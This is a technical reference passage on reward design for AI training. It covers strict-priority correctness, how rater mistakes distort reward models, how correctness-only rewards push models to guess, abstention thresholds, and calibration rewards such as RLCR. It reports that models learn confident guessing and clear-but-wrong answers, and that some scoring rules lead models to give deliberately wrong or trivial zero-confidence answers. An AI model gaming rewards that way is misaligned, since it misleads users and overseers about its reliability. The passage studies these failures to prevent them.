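In a classic experiment, 80% of people chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. The first step predicts this choice because the lowest prizes are 3,000 and 0. When the options were a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% of people chose the chance of 4,000. Here both lowest prizes are 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close for the second step to decide, so the third step selects the 4,000. Expected utility can't explain both majorities, because the first requires 3,000 to be worth more than 80% as much as 4,000 and the second requires it to be worth less.

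Across 260 problems from four earlier studies, the heuristic predicted 87% of majority choices, while three theories that weigh all the prizes and probabilities predicted 79%, 77% and 69%. That's impressive for a rule that often uses only one or two attributes, but a rule can predict what most people choose even if few of them follow it.

The heuristic also predicts choices poorly when one gamble is much better than the other. Offered a 74% chance of 88 points or an 86% chance of 19, most people sensibly took the 88, but the heuristic's second step favours the 19 because getting nothing is less likely. In another 450 problems, the heuristic beat its rivals by at least 16 percentage points when the two gambles had about the same expected value. When one gamble was worth nearly six times as much as the other on average, it predicted correctly only slightly more than half the time. Brandstätter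 and colleagues suggest that people may first look for an obviously large difference and use the heuristic when they don't find one.

That makes the heuristic a poor model of strict priority as a goal. Someone who uses it only for close calls is willing in principle to make trade-offs and just wants to avoid the work when the choice matters little. Response times fit a step-by-step process. When 121 students chose between gambles with two outcomes, their median time was 9.3 seconds if the first step should have been enough and 10.1 seconds if they should have needed all three. With five outcomes, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds.

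People may not do much arithmetic when they make trade-offs. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* finds that crude rules, such as averaging a gamble's prizes and ignoring their probabilities, predict choices well in easy problems. It also cites a study in which people explained their choices with remarks like "30% just won't happen". According to *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, a person who decides only on the attribute that varies most between two options can make many of the same choices as someone who works out each option's overall value. So we often can't tell from ordinary choices which method a person used.

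### Choices that no strict order allows

To get around this, researchers can look for choices that no lexicographic rule could produce, whatever its order and margins. Birnbaum (2010) does this in three ways in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*.

The first test holds the difference on one attribute fixed and changes everything else. If people put the worst prize strictly first, and a $20 difference in it decides one choice, the same difference should decide every other choice. The table shows the share of 238 students who preferred the second gamble in each pair, after allowing for accidental errors.

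| Fixed difference | First pair | Prefer second gamble | Other pair | Prefer second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst prize: $0 or $20 | 10% chance of $100, else $0; or 10% chance of $98, else $20 | 93% | 99% chance of $100, else $0; or 10% chance of $22, else $20 | 10% |
| Chance of the top prize: 10% or 90% | 10% chance of $100, else $0; or 90% chance of $90, else $0 | 86% | 10% chance of $100, else $55; or 90% chance of $60, else $0 | 6% |
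| Top prize: $100 or $60 | 90% chance of $100, else $20; or 90% chance of $60, else $22 | 5% | 1% chance of $100, else $0; or 99% chance of $60, else $55 | 94% |

The majority reversed in every row. Different students might have had different top priorities, so Birnbaum also compared each student's answers with the predictions of 480 combinations of priority orders and margins. Half of the students, 119, gave the same answers to all eight choices in the experiment both times they saw them. Of these, 96 matched a model that weighs all the prizes and probabilities together, using parameters from earlier research. Only 15 matched any of the lexicographic patterns.

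The second test is whether two considerations can together change a choice when neither is enough alone. In one version, 242 students started with a choice between a risky gamble (a 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50) and a safe one (an even chance of $51 or $50). Only 11% chose the safe gamble. When Birnbaum cut the chance of the $100 to 10%, that share rose to 33%. When he instead cut the lower prizes, to $0 in the risky gamble and $10 in the safe one, it rose to 22%. With both changes, 79% chose the safe gamble.

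People who decide for one reason at a time can't behave like this, even if they pick a different reason for each choice. Anyone who takes the safe gamble after both changes must do so because of one of them, and would have done the same had that change come alone. The share could be at most 33% plus 22%, or 55%. (For the best and worst prizes, Birnbaum's own version of the test was weaker, but Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008), in *Dimension integration*, improved it and found stronger evidence that people combine the two.)

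The third test varies an attribute that is the same in both options. 153 students chose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and a safer one paying $55 or $20, with the same chance of the larger amount in each. A lexicographic rule should ignore that chance because it doesn't differ between the gambles. Yet the share of students who took the safer gamble fell from 83% when the chance was 1% to 17% when it was 99%. Similarly, two responses to a medical question share a subject, but that subject could still change how much a reader cares about an error in one of them.

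These experiments are strong evidence that people usually make trade-offs when they choose between gambles, though they are weaker evidence about correctness. Many people believe that truth should come before everything else, but hardly anyone believes that about the worst prize in a lottery. Prizes also vary by degree, while an answer either matches or doesn't. Hüyük and colleagues, whose method for inferring tiers from choices found one in liver transplants, cite work going back to 1975 in which people do reason lexicographically.

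A natural way to put a yes-or-no quality strictly first is elimination by aspects, a shortcut described in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Someone using it picks the feature an option most needs, discards every option that lacks it, and moves on to the next feature. A rater who discards the wrong answers and then takes the clearest of the rest is using this shortcut. If the rater never misjudged which answers were wrong, they would be putting correctness strictly first among responses.

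Birnbaum's first test is the best one to copy. A version for this question would compare a right answer with a wrong one that is as much better as possible in every other respect. With the divisor question from earlier, the right answer could be a bare "24" and the wrong one a full, friendly lesson that makes a mistake in the last multiplication. If raters who can see the mistake still always choose the "24", strict priority has passed a demanding test. It would barely be tested if the right answer's only other flaw were a stray comma.

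### Refusing to trade at all

In surveys, researchers who ask people to put a price on a wetland or a rare species regularly find some who turn down every sum. These respondents appear to have strict priorities, but economists have argued for decades about whether to take their refusals at face value.

Some respondents who refuse every trade probably mean it. Others may be objecting to the question, because they think nobody should have to pay to keep a wetland, or that a company shouldn't be able to buy the right to drain one. Others may be simplifying a hard task by choosing whatever is best for the species and ignoring the rest of the form. And some may be willing to trade, but at a rate outside the range the survey tested. For example, a person who would accept $500 will refuse every offer in a survey that stops at $200.

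Higher offers would identify the last group, but they wouldn't distinguish people who refuse on principle from people who refuse out of annoyance. Asking about risk might help more. Someone who wouldn't accept any amount of money for the certain loss of a species might still accept a new road that slightly raises the species' risk of extinction. That person puts the species first when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. Similarly, a reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still favor giving up some accuracy for clarity.

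People who rate AI answers have the same reasons to simplify. They may have dozens of pairs to compare, often on subjects they don't know well. A rater who always picks the response with the right final answer may care about nothing else, or may be using a shortcut to finish faster. The ratings would look the same either way until the developer included pairs the shortcut couldn't decide, such as two correct responses or responses to a question with no answer key.

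### Why would someone vote for a wrong answer?

Suppose 100 raters compare a terse correct answer with a clear but wrong one, and 30 choose the wrong one. They may have seen the error and decided that the clear explanation was worth more to them. They may have looked for an error and not found it. Or they may not have looked at all, and judged the answers by length, a confident tone or a list of citations.

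A vote for a wrong answer is evidence against strict priority as a goal only if the rater knew the answer was wrong. A rater who mistakenly believed it was right may still have been putting correctness first, and would have cast the same vote.

The studies of readers described at the start of this reference fit that last possibility well. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues' trained model misled were judging whether its answers were right, so a preference for good prose over truth can't explain their mistakes. The extra confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found in readers of longer explanations looks like a shortcut, but people who can't spot errors often rely on length because they have no better cue.

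Palod and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how often such readers would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. With an explanation arguing for the answer, participants accepted about 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. The estimate assumes a rater who accepts answers at those rates, puts correctness strictly first, and uses appeal only to break ties. This rater compares a right answer with a more appealing wrong one.

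| What the rater believes | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer is right | 0.75 × 0.42 = 31.5% | Right answer |
| Only the wrong answer is right | 0.25 × 0.58 = 14.5% | Wrong answer |
| Both are right | 0.75 × 0.58 = 43.5% | Wrong answer |
| Both are wrong | 0.25 × 0.42 = 10.5% | Wrong answer |

This rater would never knowingly prefer a wrong answer, yet the wrong answer wins 68.5% of the time when it is the more appealing one. When the right answer is more appealing, the wrong one wins only 14.5% of the time. Anyone who saw only the votes would conclude that this rater cares much more about style than about correctness.

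The calculation treats the two judgements as independent, which is too pessimistic for many real pairs. When two responses end in different numbers, a rater can tell that at least one must be wrong, and might check more carefully. The participants were also high-school graduates facing difficult science problems. Professional raters working on subjects they know should do better, but developers increasingly need ratings on questions where few people can check the answer.

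A developer could help separate the explanations by telling raters which answer is right, or by giving them more time and paying them for accuracy. In the example with 30 votes for the wrong answer, each explanation on its own predicts a different pattern.

| Why 30 raters chose the wrong answer | Votes for it if they know which answer is right | Votes for it with more time and pay for accuracy |
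|---|---|---|
| They value its other qualities more | About 30 | About 30 |
| They can't find the error | Near 0 | About 30 |
| They could find it but used a shortcut | Near 0 | Near 0 |

In practice the three will be mixed. For instance, a long explanation might keep some raters from noticing an error and please others who do notice it.

Telling raters the right answer can also distort their choices. Once they know that the answer is 24, a response that says only "24" tells them nothing new, while the faulty lesson still shows them the method. They could choose the lesson without thinking it would have been the better response if they hadn't known the answer. It would be safer to ask them to choose for another student, who will see only one response and won't know whether it's right.

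Even a vote for the wrong answer under those conditions needs careful interpretation, because raters may have different tasks in mind. Someone who wants to learn how to count divisors might reasonably prefer the lesson with a mistake at the end, but someone who needs the number for a calculation would not. If the pool includes both kinds of rater, some may put correctness strictly first for their task, even though the pooled votes would show a trade-off.

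### What a reward model learns from each explanation

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss turns votes into score gaps. If 70 of 100 raters choose the right answer, the best-fitting gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85, in its favour, regardless of why the other 30 chose differently. The developer needs to know their reasons to decide what to do about the gap.

When raters know about an error and still prefer the less correct response, their choice is evidence of what they want. A correctness-first reward would then go against some raters' preferences. It may still be the right choice, for example if the mistakes would harm people other than the raters, but a developer who makes it can't claim to be following the raters' preferences.

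The gap also doesn't show how preferences are spread across raters. Perhaps 30 raters firmly prefer the wrong answer and 70 firmly prefer the right one, or perhaps all 100 lean towards the right answer and each picks the wrong one 30% of the time. Showing each rater the pair twice, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez did with gambles, would distinguish these cases. About 30 people would choose the wrong answer both times in the first case, and about 9 in the second. If the preferences are firm, a single reward model will suit one group but not the other, and a developer might do better to ask users what they need.

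If raters can't find the errors, the gap measures their ability rather than their values. Suppose raters always choose the right answer when they spot the error and flip a coin when they don't. On easy questions they spot it 90% of the time, so 95% of their votes go to the right answer and the gap is 2.94. On hard questions they spot it 20% of the time, so 60% of their votes go to the right answer and the gap is 0.41. These raters put correctness strictly first on every question, but the fitted scores make it look about seven times as important on the easy ones.

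Suppose people also prefer the clearer of two right answers 73% of the time, which is a score gap of 1. A right answer still beats a clearer wrong one by 1.94 on the easy questions, but loses to it by 0.59 on the hard ones. A model trained on these scores would learn to give clear but wrong answers to the hard questions, where readers are least able to notice the errors.

Collecting more votes doesn't help, because 100,000 raters with the same weakness would produce the same 60%. The developer needs better information about correctness, from a checker, from experts, or from tools that help raters test an answer themselves. The best argument from human ratings for a correctness-first reward is that when raters want the right answer but can't identify it, a good checker serves their goal better than their own votes do. This may not hold for a bad checker, such as the rule-based ones that Tao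 and colleagues tested, which rejected many right answers.

When raters use shortcuts, such as taking length or confidence as a sign of correctness, the reward model learns to reward length or confidence for its own sake, and training then produces more of it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased against the phrase "I'm not entirely sure". That bias could have come from raters who dislike hedging or from raters who took confidence as a sign of truth, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

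One remedy is to give the cue a term of its own when fitting the scores:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (*a* − *b*) + β × (length of A − length of B)

The developer then keeps *a* and *b* and drops the last term. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, has published rankings corrected this way for length and formatting since 2024.

The correction can remove too much, because β captures every reason people have for choosing longer answers, including good ones. For example, the explanations that Palod and colleagues tested were somewhat informative, so readers had some reason to want them. The correction also doesn't make up for what the raters failed to check. If a wrong answer and a right one are equally long and nobody looked for the error, the adjusted scores are no better than the raw ones.

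A more direct approach is to ask raters whether they think each response is correct, then how sure they are, and only then which one they prefer. A developer can ask a judge model the same questions in the same order. If a rater prefers a response they marked as wrong, they may be knowingly trading correctness for something else. If they marked it as right and a checker disagrees, their vote is little evidence of how much they value correctness. For a sample of the pairs, some raters could also see the checker's verdict before choosing on someone else's behalf. Comparing their votes with those of the other raters would give a rough estimate of how many departures from strict priority reflect what people want, and how many reflect errors they missed.

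## Does a correctness-only reward teach a model to guess?

A good checker catches errors that human raters miss, but it can also encourage guessing. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a model never loses reward by guessing.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. Giving that answer scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under any scoring that awards only 1 or 0 and gives 0 for abstaining, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

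As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birth, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 times, so under correctness-only scoring a blind guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

In training, the pressure to guess comes from guesses that happen to be right. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, six give a date, one of them correct, and two say "I don't know". The correct response gets a group-relative advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes "I don't know" less likely, while the six guesses have a positive average advantage of about 0.13. A group with no correct guess provides no training signal, and if the dates are random, about 98% of such groups have no correct guess. Most of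 the pressure therefore comes from questions on which the model has partial knowledge and often guesses correctly.

The model already guesses before this training starts. Kalai and colleagues argue that it picks up the habit while learning to predict text. They prove that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those of the text, so it doesn't cover a model that always says "I don't know". Later training could remove these guesses, but a correctness-only reward doesn't penalize them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri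 and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

Better models will guess less often because they know more, but they will still face questions they can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out that some questions can't be answered by anyone. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

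Most benchmarks also reward only correctness. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Nine mark responses right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the other, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. Developers who want to rank high on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that guess. The survey is small, though, and doesn't measure how much developers train towards these benchmarks.

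### Most right answers or fewest wrong ones?

Putting correctness strictly first can mean maximizing right answers or minimizing wrong ones before considering anything else. These goals are the same when a model must answer every question, because every answer that isn't right is wrong. If the model can abstain, the first goal favors guessing whenever it is unsure, while the second favors abstaining.

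Suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its chance of being right is 95% on each of 50 questions, 60% on each of 30, and 10% on each of the other 20. The table shows the expected results of four policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Answer if the chance is 60% or more | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Answer if the chance is 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
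| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who puts the number of right answers strictly first has to choose the policy that answers everything. The 20 long shots add 2 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and under strict priority no number of wrong answers can cancel that gain. If the developer instead puts avoiding wrong answers strictly first, they have to choose the policy that answers nothing, because even the 50 easiest questions produce 2.5 errors, which the 47.5 right answers can't offset.

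Accuracy among the questions a model chooses to answer isn't a good top tier either, because it favours a model that answers only the one question in 100 it is surest of. Ranking "I don't know" between right and wrong answers doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because it doesn't specify how much risk of error is acceptable.

To prefer either of the middle policies, a developer needs a finite exchange rate between right and wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0, and a wrong answer score −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has the expected score

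*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold *t*, below which the model should abstain. (A reward of 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer gives the same 50% threshold as *L* = 1.) The next table applies different penalties to the 100 questions.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Answer everything | Answer at 60% or more | Answer at 95% | Answer nothing |
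|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67.5 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 35 | 51 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −225 | −65 | 25 | 0 |
| 99 | 99% | −3,150 | −1,370 | −200 | 0 |

In each row, the model scores highest by answering every question where its confidence is above the threshold and saying "I don't know" to the rest. With no penalty for wrong answers, it should answer everything, which is also the best policy when right answers come strictly first. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches 100% and the best policy approaches answering nothing. At a threshold in between, an answer with exactly that confidence is as good as "I don't know". Strict priority rules out this kind of equal trade, which the continuity axiom requires.

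### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. That penalty is the threshold formula solved for *L*, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

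The ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the task and the user. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a model that guesses more does best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains more does best when it is large. A single model can adapt and do best under every penalty if the prompt states which one applies. The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to do something similar. It deducted points for wrong answers, and students knew this before they decided whether to guess.

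Training a model to adapt in this way was difficult at first. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and used the matching penalty in the reward. The model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to dividing rewards by their spread within each group.

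Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four say "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0. With a penalty of 9, they are −9 and 0. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same is true of every group with only two different rewards. The size of the penalty matters only if a group contains all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For example, with two right, four wrong and two abstaining, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.89. Such groups were rare in the training runs that He and colleagues examined, and became rarer during training.

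He and colleagues removed the division, but this let the largest penalties dominate training. To limit these penalties, they multiplied every reward for a prompt by (1 − *t*)*ᵇ* and raised *b* from 0 to 1 during training. At a 90% threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The threshold stays the same because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which choice has the higher expected reward.

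They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 math and factual questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a correctness-only reward, a fixed penalty or Explicit Risk Thresholding barely responded to the same change. A single model can therefore learn to follow a stated threshold, although 81% accuracy is well short of the stated 90%.

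An accuracy target is also weaker than a threshold for each question. In the earlier example, if the model answers the 80 questions it has at least a 60% chance of getting right, its accuracy is about 82%. That meets an overall target of 75%, but 30 of those answers have less than a 75% chance of being correct. A user who cares about each answer separately needs the threshold.

### Rewarding an honest probability

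Instead of abstaining, a model can give an answer and state how likely it is to be right, so that the reader can decide whether to rely on it. A correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model states 50% or 100%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with such a reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence on AIME problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

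Forecasters use proper scoring rules to encourage honest reporting of probabilities. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened, and it is proper if people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50%, and 0.30 from saying 100%.

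Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the correctness reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With *c* for correctness and *q* for stated confidence, the reward is

R = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

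Reporting confidence *q* in an answer whose chance of being right is *p* lowers the average reward by (*q* − *p*)², so the best report is *q* = *p*. That honest report earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, even if it would report its confidence in a worse answer honestly. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average.

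RLCR also ranks responses by correctness first. Right answers score between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so they can tie only if both have a stated confidence of zero. This is in effect a banded reward in which confidence determines a response's place within its band.

However, RLCR can give a less accurate policy a higher reward if the model has to use one method for every question. Suppose one method is right 60% of the time on every question, while another is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. If the model's stated confidence matches these probabilities, the first method earns an average reward of 0.36. The second earns (0.81 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.425, although its overall accuracy is only 55%, because its stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that can choose a method for each question avoids this problem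 by using the more accurate one each time.

RLCR is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. A stated confidence of 70% amounts to a whole set of decisions, namely to answer at every threshold below 70% and say "I don't know" at every threshold above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding up the penalty scheme over all thresholds, with suitable positive weights, produces a reward that favours both honest confidence and the likeliest answer. If a threshold *t* has the weight 2(1 − *t*), the totals over all thresholds from 0 to *q* are

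Right answer: ∫ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2*q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

Wrong answer: −∫ 2(1 − *t*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) d*t* = −*q*²

These are RLCR's rewards. With RLCR, a developer doesn't have to choose one penalty for every reader, because each reader can apply their own threshold to the stated confidence, provided the confidence is accurate.

### When the most rewarding answer is a wrong one

Not every proper scoring rule combines safely with a correctness reward. The logarithmic score, or log score, gives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. (The logarithms here are natural.) Added to a correctness reward of 1, it gives an honest report the expected reward

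*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If the model instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it earns a higher reward, 0 + log 1 = 0.

| Response, with honest confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of being right | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
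| 70% chance | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% chance | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 10% chance | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| Certain to be wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher on average than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. A larger reward for correctness reduces this problem but can't remove it. If a right answer is worth 10 points, the wrong answer scores higher only when the best attempt has less than about a 1 in 8,100 chance of success, and such cases may be rare enough to ignore.

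The Brier score can cause the same problem if its weight is too large. With a weight of *k*, an honest report earns (1 − *k*)*p* + *kp*² on average. At *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, that is −0.12, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier score is safe only for weights up to 1. Without a correctness reward, such an answer gets the best possible score. Damani and colleagues trained a model that already answered well using only the Brier score, and its accuracy fell to zero as it produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

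A condition in Tan and colleagues' theorem explains both failures. A proper scoring rule that rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones never favours a deliberately worse answer if and only if every right answer scores at least as high as every wrong one. The log score breaks this condition because a right answer with 30% confidence scores −0.20, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer with no confidence. Putting correctness first when scoring responses therefore helps make it safe to reward honesty.

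Under this condition, a developer can still penalize confident errors more harshly than RLCR does. One of Tan and colleagues' schemes gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR, but no wrong answer scores above a right one. Their experiments suggest that such schemes tend to make models underconfident compared with RLCR, which may be acceptable where a confident mistake is especially harmful.

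### RLCR compared with correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third, so many questions lacked the information needed for a confident answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

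They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Zero is perfect.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
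| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that drop could easily be chance. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of correctness-only training but still large.

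The correctness-only model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, almost exactly match its shares of wrong answers, as they would if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the unfamiliar tasks. This ability to distinguish them matters because a model could achieve a low calibration error by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which would not help readers decide which answers to trust.

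RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which may explain some of the improvement in calibration. To check, Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the correctness-only model's 92.

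They repeated the comparison with mathematics as the training task and with two other starting models. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Starting model and training task | Familiar tasks, correctness only | Familiar tasks, RLCR | Unfamiliar tasks, correctness only | Unfamiliar tasks, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 | 52.5% / 0.49 | 50.9% / 0.25 |
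| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% / 0.38 | 61.3% / 0.09 | 50.8% / 0.48 | 49.3% / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% / 0.36 | 61.8% / 0.23 | 65.5% / 0.29 | 65.6% / 0.17 |

RLCR improved calibration every time. Its effect on accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was inconsistent, so the 2.3-point gain in the main experiment probably isn't a general benefit. The accuracy losses on familiar tasks were all below one point.

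On HotpotQA, the log score lowered accuracy only to 59.5%, but it caused a collapse in a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed to be highly uncertain. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next from five options, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score chose the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while RLCR's model was right 34.4% of the time with a calibration error of 0.02. Tan and colleagues later found that rewards of the unsafe kind can also lead models to deliberately answer some questions wrongly in practical datasets, so the HotpotQA result does not show that the log score is safe.

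### Where later attempts fell short

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. RLCR improved calibration, but their own method, DCPO, had 4.3% higher average accuracy than RLCR and was as accurate as correctness-only training. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It scores that confidence partly against the success rate of the whole group of responses, which is steadier than the correctness of a single response. DCPO's calibration error averaged 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training.

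Their explanation is that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. But the proof leaves out that raising such a model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. RLCR's expected reward, 2*pq* − *q*², includes this effect and never falls when accuracy, *p*, rises. However, it rises at a rate of 2*q*, so the reward for improving an answer is weak when the model's confidence, *q*, is low. At 20% confidence, one extra point of accuracy raises the expected reward by 0.4 points, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. RLCR may therefore teach a model less on the hard problems where its confidence is lowest, which could explain some of the loss on competition mathematics.

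In other runs, stated confidence barely changed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run (437 steps), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs show that calibration doesn't come automatically, but they were only lightly tuned, so the reward might still work on this model.

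A lack of variety in the stated confidences could cause such a failure. If every response in a group states 92%, the right ones all earn 0.99 and the wrong ones all earn −0.85. The update can't favour a lower confidence because no response in the group states one. After division by the spread, the advantages are identical to those from correctness alone. Leaving out that division, as Damani and colleagues did, wouldn't help such a group.

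*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports evidence for this account. In runs with RLCR, DCPO and a similar method, models tried few different confidence values on each question. Calibration error fell during training, but confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning the models on confidence statements before reinforcement learning doubled the variety of values and improved both measures without reducing accuracy. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) instead uses a reward based on confidence thresholds. This reward produced better calibration than RLCR on two broad collections of exam questions, and the paper credits the thresholds with keeping confidence from collapsing.

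A proper scoring rule isn't always necessary in practice. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested an improper reward based on the absolute difference between confidence and correctness. In theory, a model maximises this reward by stating 100% confidence whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% otherwise. But the trained models were about as accurate and well calibrated as those trained with proper rules, so training evidently didn't reach that policy.

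Training a model to follow a stated threshold can also work as well as training it to state its confidence, as RLCR does. He and colleagues found that their threshold method matched RLCR's calibration with a 4-billion-parameter model and produced fewer overconfident answers with a 30-billion-parameter model. The threshold method suits applications where the model must decide whether to answer, while RLCR gives a confidence score to which readers can apply different thresholds.

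## Where do hedged answers and "I don't know" belong in the ranking?
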